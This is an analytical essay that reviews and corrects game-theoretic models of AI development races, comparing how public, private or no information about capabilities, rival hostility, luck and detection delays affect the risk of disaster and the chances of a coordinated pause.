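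With private information, the dangerous races are between weak teams, but when capabilities are public, a race between strong teams can be just as dangerous if they are close. If μ were 10, teams at 9.9 and 9.8 would be near the top of the range, but with e = 1 the leader's safety would be only 0.1, the same as in a race between teams at 0.2 and 0.1. Emery-Xu and colleagues likewise argue that a capable state will cut corners if it can see that its rival is close.

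A larger lead is not always safer in other models. *Safety Not Guaranteed* examines when states deploy a risky technology before they have learned how to make it safe. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise its results as showing that a larger gap between the competitors lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. In the basic race, only the winner's AI can do damage. If a desperate laggard could also deploy a dangerous system, a large lead would be less reassuring.

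In the model, reducing enmity is the obvious remaining way to increase safety when the lead is small. Bova and colleagues build on the public-information condition to study a windfall clause, under which companies promise to donate a large share of any extreme profits from AI. The clause makes winning worth less compared with losing, so the leader can choose more safety with the same lead.

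## Which of the three information conditions is the most dangerous?

In the basic model, a race is safest when no team knows anything about capabilities. Either private or public information can be the most dangerous condition, depending on the capability range μ and the enmity e. With two teams, the formulas for disaster risk simplify as follows.

- **No information:** 1 − μ/(2e) until μ reaches 2e, and zero after that
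- **Private information:** 1 − 2μ/[3(1 + e)] until μ reaches 1 + e, and (1 + e)²/(3μ²) after that
- **Public information:** 1 − μ/(3e) until μ reaches e, and e/μ − e²/(3μ²) after that

| Enmity | μ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
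| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

At maximum enmity, private and public information are equally dangerous when μ is 1 or less, and public information is more dangerous when μ is above 1. At an enmity of 0.5, private information is more dangerous when μ is 1 or less, and public information is more dangerous when μ is 2 or more.

### Why no information is always safest

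The proof works for any number of teams. Suppose for a moment that safety levels could go above 1. The winner's average safety would then be

- μ/(en) with no information
- nμ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] with private information
- μ/[e(n + 1)] with public information

The public figure is lower than the no-information figure because n + 1 is larger than n. The private figure is also lower than the no-information figure because en² is less than (n + 1)(en − e + 1). That product equals en² + n + 1 − e, which is larger than en² because e is at most 1.

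In the actual model, safety cannot exceed 1. Under private and public information, this limit can only reduce the winner's average safety. With no information, all teams choose the same safety level, so the limit matters only when every team is fully safe and there is no risk. The no-information condition is therefore never more dangerous than the other two.

*AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a 2018 blog post, offers an intuition that helps to explain why ignorance is safer than public information. In a race that the highest score always wins, a team that knows its rivals' capabilities may find that a tiny cut in safety turns a certain loss into a certain win. When the team is uncertain about its rivals, the same cut only slightly improves its odds. This can't explain the whole ranking, because private information also leaves teams uncertain about their rivals,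 yet it is sometimes the most dangerous condition.

### Where private and public information change places

The comparison is simplest at maximum enmity. With public information, the leader's safety equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1. With private information, a team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/n, which is its average lead in the races it wins. The leader's average safety is therefore the same in both conditions, as long as no lead exceeds 1. Auction theorists call this result revenue equivalence.

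Once leads above 1 are possible, the limit on safety means that, with public information, a leader's very safe races no longer make up for its very close ones. At μ = 2, for example, a leader with a capability of 1.8 has a safety level of 0.9 with private information but averages only 0.72 with public information.

Lower enmity favours public information. The public leader's safety is its lead divided by e, so it doubles when enmity falls from 1 to 0.5, unless it reaches 1 first. With two teams and private information, a team's safety is x/(1 + e), and the same fall in enmity raises it by only a third. Public information is therefore safer at low μ, where few leads are large enough for complete safety. At high μ, many leads are larger than complete safety requires, and the excess adds no safety.

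To find where the two risks are equal, one can set

(1 + e)²/(3μ²) = e/μ − e²/(3μ²)

and multiply both sides by 3μ². This gives

μ = [(1 + e)² + e²]/(3e)

The formula holds only if the resulting μ is at least 1 + e, which is true for enmities up to about 0.62. At higher enmities, the crossing comes where the other private-information formula still applies, and it is the solution above e of

2μ³ − 3(1 + e)μ² + 3e(1 + e)μ − e²(1 + e) = 0

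At e = 1, this reduces to 2(μ − 1)³ = 0, so μ = 1.

| Enmity | μ at which the risks are equal |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.07 |
| 0.3 | 1.98 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 |
| 0.8 | 1.54 |
| 0.9 | 1.44 |
| 1 | 1.00 |

Private information is more dangerous below these values and public information is more dangerous above them, except at an enmity of 1, where the two are equally dangerous below the crossing. The crossing values also depend on the number of teams. With five teams, they are about 1.4 for an enmity of 0.1 and about 1.9 for an enmity of 0.5.

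The journal version of Emery-Xu and colleagues' paper misstates the condition for public information to be more dangerous. It gives μ > [(1 + e)³ + e²]/(3e), but the cube should be a square. At an enmity (e) of 0.5, the published formula puts the threshold at μ = 2.42, but public information is already more dangerous at μ = 2, with a risk of 23% against 19%. Even with the square, the condition is correct only for enmities up to 0.62. The paper's main illustration uses an enmity of 0.9 and a μ of 1.44, where the basic model's two risks are almost exactly equal, at 49.5%.

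With two teams, public information raises the risk by at most 15 percentage points compared with private information. The largest increase, from 12% to 27%, occurs at maximum enmity and a μ of about 3.3. But at an enmity of 0.1 and a μ of 0.5, private information raises the risk by 51 points compared with public information, from 19% to 70%.

### When skill matters much more than risk-taking

Risk falls towards zero in every condition as μ grows, but much faster with private information. Armstrong and colleagues explain the difference by considering what has to happen for a race to be dangerous.

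With private information, a race is dangerous only if all n teams have capabilities below T = en − e + 1, which has probability (T/μ)ⁿ. With public information, a race is dangerous if the second team is within e of the leader. When μ is large, this has probability about ne/μ, and the average risk in those races is about one half, so the overall risk is roughly ne/(2μ).

If μ doubles, the public risk roughly halves. The private risk falls to a quarter with two teams and to 1/32 with five. At μ = 10 and maximum enmity, the differences are already large:

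| Teams | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3% | 9.7% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 21.9% |

An extra team makes it less likely that every team is weak but more likely that some team is close behind the leader. When success depends heavily on skill, having more teams therefore strengthens the case for keeping capabilities secret.

### How μ and enmity change the risk

A higher μ never raises the risk in any of the three conditions. When μ is close to zero, teams take almost no precautions, regardless of what they know, because a tiny cut in safety can overcome any difference in skill. Armstrong and colleagues think people can do little about μ, since it depends mostly on the technology. Their best suggestion is to direct research towards approaches where taking risks brings little advantage.

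Lower enmity also reduces risk in each condition, except where the risk is already zero. With no information or public information, the risk depends only on the ratio of μ to e, so halving enmity has the same effect as doubling μ. With private information, the risk depends on the ratio of μ to T instead, and for two teams, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 has the same effect as raising μ by only a third. When μ is low, efforts to make competitors less hostile therefore reduce risk least if each team knows only its own capability. At μ = 1, the same fall in enmity lowers the risk by 50 percentage points with no information, 25 with public information and 11 with private information. This order doesn't hold at higher μ. At μ = 2, for example, two teams with no information are already fully safe, so lower enmity helps only in the other two conditions.

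Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity through trust, shared discoveries, joint projects and common aims. They note in a footnote that secrecy can make trust harder to build. The EA Forum encyclopedia entry *AI race* adds that the model itself could be hazardous if people conclude from it that secrecy is safer and then find it harder to cooperate.

Openness could also lower enmity between teams, which could matter more than the direct effect of information. At μ = 2 and maximum enmity, two teams face a 33% risk with private information and a 42% risk with public information. If openness lowered enmity from 1 to about 0.76, the public risk would also fall to 33%, and any further fall in enmity would make openness safer. The model treats enmity as fixed, so it can't show whether openness would lower it.

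### What the original paper claims

The best-known statement of the result is too strong. Armstrong and colleagues write in their abstract that the more teams know about each other's capabilities and their own, "the more the danger increases", and they make much the same claim in their conclusion.

They are more careful in the section that compares the conditions, where they say that no information is always safest but that public information can be safer than private information when μ and enmity are both low. They suggest encouraging teams to share more in those situations and to guard their knowledge when μ or enmity is higher. They say that private information is safer than public information at maximum enmity, although their formulas give the same risk for both when μ is 1 or less.

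Risk rises when teams that know nothing about capabilities learn either their own or everyone's. If they already know their own, learning their rivals' can raise or lower the risk. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 1, the risk is zero with no information, 56% with private information and 42% with public information.

Many readers will have seen only the stronger claim. MIRI's notice and *AI arms race*, Armstrong's post on the forum LessWrong, both reproduced the abstract. *Racing Dynamics*, a later wiki article, says the paper found that more information about competitors' capabilities increases danger. The abstract of *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 draft of Emery-Xu and colleagues' paper, also says the original paper found public information more dangerous than private information. The journal version adds that this applies when enmity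 is high.

Other summaries are more accurate. The EA Forum entry claims only that risk rises when teams move from no information to either of the other conditions. Bova and colleagues write that more knowledge "can result in" higher risk.

A commenter on Armstrong's post doubted even the claim about a team's own capability, because a lab might become much more careful if its leaders came to believe that their work threatened human survival. In the model, a team that learns its capability learns only how likely it is to win. A real lab that finds its system unexpectedly powerful may also learn something about the danger, which could make the lab more careful.

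### Does the ranking depend on the model's simplifications?

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that with enough luck in who wins, public information can be safer than private information in cases where private information is safer in the basic model. The basic model also assumes that capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ, and that each unit of safety lowers the score by one unit. These two simplifications matter even in a race without luck.

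Emery-Xu and colleagues assume, "without much loss of generality", that capabilities are evenly spread. This is reasonable for many common distributions. With two teams and maximum enmity, a bell curve or an exponential distribution gives the same order, with no information safest and public information at least as dangerous as private information.

But the order can change if most teams are weak and a few are much stronger. Suppose a team has an 80% chance of a capability between 0 and 0.4, and a 20% chance of one between 0.4 and 2.4, with all values in each range equally likely. At maximum enmity, no information is the most dangerous condition, with a risk of 69%, compared with 61% for private information and 62% for public information. A team that knows nothing has to prepare for a close race against another weak team, so it cuts its safety to 0.31. If it turns out to be one of the strong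 teams, most of that risk was unnecessary, and it could have been more careful if it had known its own capability.

The assumption that each unit of safety lowers a team's score by the same amount may be even more important. In practice, the first precautions probably lower the score only a little and the last ones lower it much more. Changing the score from x − s to x − s² is one way to represent this. Complete safety still lowers the score by one unit, but a safety level of 0.5 now lowers it by only a quarter of a unit. A score of x − √s can represent the opposite case, in which the first precautions lower the score the most. With two teams, μ = 1 and maximum enmity, the risks are as follows.

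| Score | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| x − s (constant price) | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| x − s² (first precautions cheap) | 50% | 54% | 47% |
| x − √s (first precautions expensive) | 0% | 78% | 83% |

When the first precautions slow a team only slightly, public information becomes the safest condition. A leader with a small lead no longer has to give up nearly all its safety. With a lead of 0.04, for example, it can keep a safety level of 0.2 instead of 0.04, so close races are less dangerous than before. The advantage over no information is small and doesn't hold for every μ. At μ = 2 the risk is 28% with public information and 29% with no information, and at μ = 4 teams with no information are fully safe again.

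## Does the ranking hold when chance helps to decide the winner?

In the basic model, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, online 2023, print 2024) let chance decide some races in a two-team version. Luck makes teams more careful, because cutting corners no longer guarantees a win. They also conclude that public information is safer than private information unless luck matters very little. But that conclusion depends on a formula that is wrong when luck plays any part, and a correct calculation for the paper's main example shows that private information is safer.

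### How luck enters the race

Write k for a team's score, its capability minus its safety. Team i beats team j with probability

P(i wins) = exp(m × k_i) / [exp(m × k_i) + exp(m × k_j)]

where exp(z) means 2.718… raised to the power z. (The letter e still stands for enmity.) Economists call this a logistic contest function. Only the gap between the two scores matters, and the odds in favour of the higher score are exp(m × gap) to 1. The number m is the decisiveness of the race.

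| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of winning with a score 0.1 higher | 0.4 higher | 1 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 52% | 60% | 73% |
| 5 | 62% | 88% | 99% |
| 10 | 73% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

At m = 0 the race is a coin toss. As m grows without limit, even the smallest lead guarantees a win, and the race becomes the one Armstrong and colleagues studied. The last column also shows what a team gains by giving up all its precautions when an equally capable rival keeps all of its own.

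### What the teams choose

With no information, both teams again choose the same safety level. A small cut, ε, raises a team's chance of winning by ε times the average of m × P × (1 − P) over all possible draws. Putting this in place of ε/μ in the earlier calculation gives

s = μ/(2eR), where R = [2/(mμ)] × ln[(1 + exp(mμ))/2] − 1

up to a maximum of 1. R rises from 0 at m = 0 towards 1 as m grows, so luck always raises safety unless it is already complete. Without luck, R is 1 and the formula gives μ/(2e), as in the basic model.

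With public information there is no such formula. If P is the leader's chance of winning and neither team is fully safe, the two safety levels satisfy

s_leader − (1 − e) × s_second = 1/[m(1 − P)]

s_second − (1 − e) × s_leader = 1/(mP)

P depends on both safety levels, so solving the equations takes a computer or lengthy work by hand unless the teams are equally capable. In that case, each team chooses s = 2/(em), up to a maximum of 1, whereas without luck both would give up all their safety.

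The next table returns to the running example, with e = 1, and compares a race without luck to one with m = 5.

| Lead | Leader's safety, no luck | Disaster risk, no luck | Leader's safety, m = 5 | Second team's safety, m = 5 | Leader's chance of winning, m = 5 | Disaster risk, m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 99% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 50% | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 60% | 0.58 | 0.31 | 65% | 52% |
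| 1.1 | 1.00 | 0% | 1.00 | 0.24 | 84% | 12% |
| 1.5 | 1.00 | 0% | 1.00 | 0.21 | 97% | 2% |

Luck makes close races much safer, but it makes lopsided ones slightly more dangerous. The second team becomes less careful the further it falls behind, and luck sometimes lets it win.

In the basic model, close rivals who know each other's capabilities take almost no precautions. Leading AI labs, however, published results about their capabilities and still invested in safety. In a summary of the paper on the EA Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager explain this by the effect of chance on close races. Their explanation is reasonable, but low enmity or precautions that require little sacrifice would have the same effect.

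For private information, the paper gives the rule

s(x) = ∫ F(c)^e dc / F(x)^e

up to a maximum of 1, where the integral runs from minus infinity to x. F(c) is the probability that a team's capability, adjusted up or down for luck, is below c. Without luck, F(c) is c/μ and the rule becomes x/(1 + e), which is correct for two teams.

### The published ranking

Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that risk rises with m under no information and private information, unless risk is zero. For public information, they prove only that risk is higher when m is extremely large than when it is close to zero. In their simulations, risk under public information rises steeply with m, then falls slightly once m passes about 20. They also find that private information is always at least as risky as no information.

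They also find that the ranking of the other two conditions can change with m. At μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, public information is safer than private information when m is below 6 and more dangerous when m is above 6. The 2022 draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gives a risk of 36% with private information and 31% with public information at m = 4. At m = 7, the risk is 45% with private information and 47% with public information. (The draft says that these figures are for an enmity of 0.2, but they fit only 0.9.) The difference then disappears as m grows, because the basic model gives almost equal risks for the two conditions at this μ and enmity.

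They explain the switch by how quickly teams respond to luck. When close rivals can see each other's capabilities, their scores are nearly equal, so if luck plays no part, a tiny cut in safety can decide the race. With some luck involved, the same cut improves a team's chance of winning much less, and both teams quickly become more careful. With private information, the more capable team usually has a clear lead in score, so a little luck rarely changes the winner and teams have less reason to adjust. Weak teams keep taking risks because they cannot see when a rival is too far ahead to catch, and luck lets them win more often.

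### Why the switch is probably an error

This explanation is correct about close rivals, but the part about weak teams depends on the private-information formula, which is exact only without luck. The proof in the 2022 draft treats luck as part of a rival's capability, as if the rival chose its safety after learning how lucky it would be. In the game that the paper describes, teams choose their safety before luck is determined.

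The private-information formula fails a simple test. If μ is close to zero, all teams are practically equal and there is nothing to learn about capabilities, so all three conditions should give the same safety. At maximum enmity, the equations for no information and public information both give 2/m, but the private-information formula gives only 1.39/m, which makes teams look more reckless than they would be.

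The correct rule has no simple formula, because each team's best choice depends on the scores of every possible rival. The rule can still be found numerically. At μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, the approximate risks are as follows.

| Decisiveness (m) | No information | Private information, published formula | Private information, corrected | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 36% | 23% | 31% |
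| 7 | 7% | 45% | 38% | 47% |
| no luck | 20% | 49.5% | 49.5% | 49.5% |

The corrected risk is lower than the public risk at both m = 4 and m = 7, so there is no sign that their order switches at m = 6. The no-information condition is still the safest, and risk still rises with m.

Luck makes weak teams considerably more careful. Cutting safety by ε can never raise a team's chance of winning by more than mε times its current chance. A team with a safety level below 1/m would therefore gain by becoming more careful, whatever it knows. At m = 4, no team chooses a safety level below 0.25. Under the corrected rule, a team with a capability of 0.07 chooses a safety level of about 0.42, compared with 0.04 when there is no luck.

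When m = 1.5 and information is private, even a team with zero capability has no reason to cut its safety if its rivals are fully safe, so there is no risk. With public information, a team that is 1.4 behind the leader lowers its safety to about 0.87. It knows that it will probably lose, so it gives up little by lowering its safety. A weak team with private information has to consider that its rivals may be weak too, in which case it has a good chance of winning and more to lose if its own AI then fails.

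Luck can also reverse the order of private and public information in the opposite direction from the reversal in the paper. At μ = 0.5 and e = 0.5, the basic model gives a risk of 78% with private information and 67% with public information. At m = 6, the risk is about 26% with private information and 28% with public information, so private information becomes slightly safer. With no information, the risk is about 12%.

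These examples remove the main support for the claim that openness is safer when research is uncertain, though they don't prove that private information is safer whenever luck matters. Emery-Xu and colleagues base part of their advice about disclosure on that claim. Their other main finding, that luck makes close and visible competition less dangerous, does not depend on the faulty formula.

### When the loser can also cause a disaster

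In the basic model, only the winner's safety matters. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this by making the safety of the outcome a weighted average, with weight γ on the winner's safety and 1 − γ on the loser's. The basic model is the case where γ = 1. At γ = 0.5, the loser's safety matters as much as the winner's, which could happen if the loser runs dangerous tests of its own.

With no information, the new weighting multiplies the teams' safety by

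γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e)

before the maximum of 1 applies. At μ = 1.44, e = 0.9 and no luck, safety falls from 0.80 to 0.44 when γ falls from 1 to 0.5, and the risk rises from 20% to 56%. A team still pays the full price of its precautions in a lower score, but if it wins, half of the benefit now depends on its rival. Each team therefore has a reason to leave safety to the other. Economists know this problem from public goods such as clean air.

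The paper finds the same direction in the other two conditions, using simulations for public information. It also finds that if enmity is below 1, weak teams become more careful because their safety counts even when they lose. Moderately capable teams are then the most careless, and they win more often than weak teams do. The private-information formula in this extension contains the same mistake about luck, so its exact figures are unreliable.

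### Enmity and the cost of a disaster

Higher enmity still lowers safety, but luck affects how much enmity there can be before safety falls. Two equal teams with public information stay fully safe as long as enmity is no more than 2/m, which is 0.4 at m = 5 but only 0.1 at m = 20. Without luck, any enmity makes them give up all their safety. The paper's simulations show the same pattern across all draws, with risk rising fastest at low enmity when the race is decisive or the loser's safety counts heavily.

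Enmity in this model reflects both the hostility between rivals and the advantage that the technology gives the winner. If that advantage is large, a state may lose a great deal even when a friendly rival wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues give fighter jets and tanks as examples where the advantage is small. Even bitter rivals have little reason to take extreme risks over the next generation of either, because they lose little by coming second.

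Their last extension lets states differ in how bad they think a disaster would be. Instead of 0, a disaster is worth d to a state, where a higher d means that the state minds it less. If two equal teams with public information both have the same d, their safety becomes

s = 2(1 − d)/(em)

so it halves when d rises from 0 to 0.5. If only one of them minds less, the other becomes less careful too, because its rival's lower safety raises the rival's score and also makes a loss worth less.

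The paper connects a high d with autocracies, arguing that democracies try harder to avoid casualties in war. The model does not test this assumption about governments. It does predict that carelessness spreads from one team to another, and this result would apply equally to two companies with different attitudes to risk.

### Is late research more decisive than early research?

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be low early in a field, while researchers are still searching for an approach that works, and high near the end of a race or when a new technology is an improved version of an existing one. The 2022 draft applies this to AI. If researchers can reach transformative AI (AI powerful enough to change society fundamentally) by adding computing power to known algorithms, a lead in capability should matter a lot. If they need a new idea, a weaker team might find it first.

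This is plausible, but it combines two kinds of uncertainty. Everyone may know roughly when a technology will arrive, while the order in which teams finish can still depend on a failed training run or a late chip delivery. The paper treats confidence about the speed of research as a sign of high m, although m measures only how reliably a higher score beats a lower one. Its evidence from the atomic bomb project mostly concerns such confidence.

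The value of m also depends on how much precautions slow a team down. In the model, complete safety always lowers a team's score by one unit, so m describes luck relative to that reduction. Chance already has very little effect at m = 6, where a team that drops all its precautions beats an equal, fully cautious rival more than 99% of the time. Even just before the finish, m would be far lower if precautions took three weeks and ordinary research delays took several months. But m could be high while the field was still young if precautions took two years.

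Teams may also disagree about m. The paper assumes that they all know it and that it never changes, and leaves other cases to future work. A state that expects luck to matter might still cut corners if it thought its rival believed the race was decisive, since it would expect the rival to cut corners first.

The journal article places AI at an early stage. It warns against hype about the imminent arrival of transformative AI and cites a survey in which experts gave, on average, a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at all job tasks by 2060. AI has since advanced faster than this view suggested, as Anthropic's delayed release of its Mythos-class models illustrates. If the paper is right about early and late research, AI has already moved some way towards the decisive end, where teams take more risk in all three conditions.

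### Would two states choose to pause?

Roussel and colleagues use nearly the same contest in their May 2026 paper, but ask when it would be in two states' own interest to stop developing superintelligence. They define superintelligence as AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant fields. Each state either pauses, with a safety level of 1, or races, with a safety level of 0.85. The 0.85 reflects a 15% risk, which they base on surveys of AI researchers. Both states know the capability gap.

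The variable σ, which equals 1/m, represents luck, and the winner's advantage, W, plays the role of enmity. The main change from the basic model is that each state loses C in a disaster, and C can be larger than 1. A disaster can therefore be much worse than losing the race, even when the winner's advantage is at its maximum. In the basic model, the two are equally bad at maximum enmity.

Both states can stably pause if the weaker one has no reason to break away and race. That requires

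C ≥ (W/0.15) × [1 − exp(−0.15/σ)] × P − 1

where P is the stronger state's chance of winning when both pause. With W = 1, the formula gives these minimum values of C.

| Lead | σ = 0.1 (m = 10) | σ = 0.2 (m = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 4.1 | 2.1 |

More luck lowers the minimum at any lead, because racing becomes a less reliable way to win. A larger lead raises it, because the weaker state then has little to lose by racing, since its own risky system matters only in the unlikely event that it wins. With a lead of 0.4, the stronger state prefers to pause whatever its rival does, so if C is too low, the stronger state pauses and the weaker one races, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion".

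At σ = 0.1, two equal states both race if C is below 1.6 and both pause if it is above about 8.9. Between these values, each state does best by doing what the other does, so a pause depends on trust. Doubling σ to 0.2 narrows this range to between 0.8 and 2.2, so luck also makes a pause less dependent on trust.

Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. But in their equations one of the two states always wins, so σ measures only uncertainty about which one. The model would need a separate term for the possibility that neither state succeeds, and that possibility could affect the value of a pause differently from σ.

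Their model also doesn't compare different levels of information, since the gap is always public. They conjecture that uncertainty about who is ahead would make a pause easier to sustain, and a small example supports this. Suppose W = 1, σ = 0.1 and both states know that one of them leads by 0.4, but neither knows which. Pausing is better for both, whatever the other does, even if C is zero. Once they learn who leads, the weaker state will pause only if C is at least 4.1. Uncertainty makes pausing more attractive to the weaker state because it has to allow for an even chance that it leads, and a leader gains almost nothing by racing.

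## Does seeing a rival's progress help when teams can respond to it?

In the models so far, each team chooses once, so it can use information about its rivals only to decide how much risk to take. In a race that lasts for months or years, a team can also watch what a rival does and adjust. It may then hold back as long as its rival does the same.

In the earlier example with capabilities of 1.0 and 0.9, the weaker team gained by cutting its safety if the stronger team didn't respond, but it ended up far worse off once the two had undercut each other. A weaker team that expected this response would do better not to cut its safety. In the basic model, it has no such reason to hold back, because neither team can respond to the other's choice.

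In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh quote these remarks in *Racing to Ruin* (July 2026) and ask why coordination is so hard. In that paper and its follow-up, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026), they model two firms that watch each other as they develop a dangerous technology.

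### When firms stop for good

In *Racing to Ruin*, both firms advance at the same constant speed until they stop, and stopping is permanent. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, or chance of disaster per unit of time, depends on the frontier (the technology of the more advanced firm) and never falls as the frontier advances. Once both firms have stopped, the risk ends and they keep earning profits from what they have built.

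If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the frontier cannot pass a certain ceiling. The ceiling depends on the tradeoff a firm faces when its rival has just stopped at the same level of technology. Continuing a little longer would increase the firm's profit but put all its future profits at risk. The ceiling is the first point at which the hazard is at least as high as the rate of profit growth.

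A firm that stops at the ceiling can predict that its rival will see this and stop too, because the rival no longer gains by going on alone. Either firm can therefore end the race by stopping, and at the ceiling each prefers that to continuing. Fudenberg and Koh point out that the argument also works for more than two firms.

They also find a floor, the point where a firm would stop if its rival had never developed anything. This result assumes that a rival's progress never weakens a firm's own incentive to advance.

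In one example, the firms compete for shares of a prize. A firm's own progress makes its prize grow at a rate of 0.3. When the firms are level, progress also increases its share, which adds another 0.5 to its profit growth. The hazard starts at 0.2 and rises exponentially.

| Where the frontier stops | Technology level | Hazard at that point | Total risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best point for both to stop together | 1.0 | 0.30 | 22% |
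| Floor | 1.9 | 0.43 | 44% |
| Ceiling | 3.5 | 0.80 | 78% |

Both firms would prefer to stop together at 1.0, but neither will, because a firm that continued alone could take some of its rival's share. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh compute for these values, both firms continue to the ceiling. Instant observation keeps the race from going on forever, but it does not make the race safe in this example.

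### When news of a stop arrives late

Now suppose a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay, which averages 1/ω, so a higher ω means faster detection. During the delay, the firm that has stopped loses ground and still faces the hazard its rival creates. If detection is slow enough, neither firm gains by stopping first, so in one equilibrium both race until disaster strikes. Even then, the firms could stop together if each expected the other to.

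The main numerical example has a constant hazard (λ) of 1 and a discount rate (r) of 0.1. A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate (α) of 0.5, and its rival's progress lowers it at a rate (β) of 0.25. If the unit of time is a year, the firms discount future profits by about 10% a year, and racing leads to disaster after one year on average. Since the hazard is higher than α from the start, the ceiling is zero, and both firms would stop immediately if they could see each other. Measured in years of current profit, a firm can expect

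- 10 if both firms stop now
- 1.18 if both race until disaster
- 0.74 if it stops and its rival never does

(The discount rate here is lower than α − β, which breaks a condition that Fudenberg and Koh state, but the hazard is high enough to keep all these payoffs finite.)

Stopping first is better than endless racing when ω is greater than

rα/(λ − α + β)

which is 1/15 in this example. Endless racing is therefore an equilibrium only if the average delay is at least 15 years. With a delay that long, the chance that the rival finds out before disaster strikes is only 1 in 16. Even so, stopping first is as good as racing, because the safe outcome is worth so much more. At a hazard of 0.6 the limit is about 7 years, which is still far longer than a company or state could plausibly hide whether it was developing AI. In these examples, slow detection alone is a weak explanation for why firms would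 race to disaster.

With faster detection, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium of this example, but each would rather stop second. The firm that stops second keeps advancing until it learns that its rival has stopped, so it ends up slightly ahead. A shorter detection delay shrinks this advantage and gives a firm less reason to hold out for it. Fudenberg and Koh prove a general limit on how far the race can run past the ceiling. If detection takes a day on average, this limit is about 15 days of extra racing in this example, which would add a disaster risk of at most about 4%.

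### When a firm doubts that its rival will ever stop

So far, each firm has known that its rival is rational and would stop if that was in its interest. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a rival might be a "crazy type" that never stops, whatever it sees. Such a rival could be rational in the ordinary sense but believe that the technology is safe.

A firm can now stop at the same time as a rational rival, without waiting for proof that the rival has stopped. It can also stop first and hope that its rival is rational and will follow once it learns of the stop. Both options are risky, because a firm that stops when its rival is crazy gets 0.74, while racing would have given it 1.18.

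The outcome depends on how much the firms trust each other, meaning the probability each assigns to its rival being rational. With an average detection delay of two years, the example has three zones.

- **Below 8.7%**, no firm ever stops in any equilibrium, even if both are in fact rational.
- **Between 8.7% and 17.4%**, rational firms can stop together immediately, but there is also an equilibrium in which nobody stops.
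- **Above 17.4%**, endless racing is no longer a certain outcome in any equilibrium, because a firm would gain by stopping first. Two rational firms might still both race forever, but the probability of this falls quickly as trust grows. When each firm thinks its rival is as likely to be rational as not, it is at most about 4%.

Detecting sooner that a rival has stopped racing makes stopping first more attractive, because a rational rival will follow sooner. But it makes stopping together harder, because a firm can keep racing until it has proof that its rival has stopped, and faster detection shortens that wait. If both firms wait for proof, neither stops.

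For example, if each firm gives its rival an 8.3% chance of being rational, the rival is about 11 times as likely to be crazy as rational. A firm that stops loses 0.44 if its rival is crazy, so stopping is worthwhile only if it gains the firm at least 4.8 when the rival is rational.

| Average detection delay | Gain from stopping together instead of waiting for proof | Gain from stopping first instead of racing forever | What rational firms can do |
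|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 5.9 | 1.0 | stop together at once |
| 1 year | 3.1 | 3.5 | only race |
| 4 months | 1.4 | 5.9 | one stops, the other follows |

Stopping together is an equilibrium when the detection delay is longer than about 2.3 years. If the delay is between about 7 months and 2.3 years, no team stops. Below about 7 months, it becomes worthwhile for a team to stop first. A moderate improvement in detection can therefore be worse than no improvement.

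Very fast detection does not bring back the original way of stopping, though. With a delay of 4 months, rational firms can stop together only if each thinks the other is at least 24% likely to be rational. If they put that chance at 8.3%, one firm has to stop first while the other keeps racing until it learns that the first has stopped. There are also equilibria in which both keep racing for a long time because each would rather stop second.

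Even if firms could see instantly when a rival stopped, they would still need some trust in each other. Endless racing would remain an equilibrium unless each firm thought there was at least a 4.7% chance that its rival was rational. This threshold is low because racing is so dangerous in the example. If the hazard were 0.6 instead of 1, the threshold would be about 13%.

### When firms can change their speed

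The results in *Racing to Ruin* depend on firms being unable to restart and on the risk ending once both have stopped. Fudenberg and Koh say that if firms could restart, the threat of a restart could keep a race going beyond the ceiling or persuade firms to stop well before it. If the technology stayed dangerous after development stopped, firms would care about how fast the hazard was growing, not how high it was. A severe but constant hazard would then give them no reason to stop, since they would face it either way.

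*Cooperating against Catastrophe* changes both assumptions. Each firm can choose any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. Safety research raises a safety threshold at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1. There is no hazard while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, existing systems remain dangerous even during a pause, until the threshold catches up. Firms that pace stay exactly at the threshold. Amodei publicly advocated this policy in the month the paper appeared.

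Fudenberg and Koh first look for equilibria in which firms base their speed only on current capabilities and safety, not on past behaviour. When the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ, there are three regions.

- **λ below (1 − g)(α − β):** racing is an equilibrium, but permanent pacing is not.
- **λ between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α:** both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- **λ above (1 − g)α:** pacing is an equilibrium, but a strategy of racing in every situation is not.

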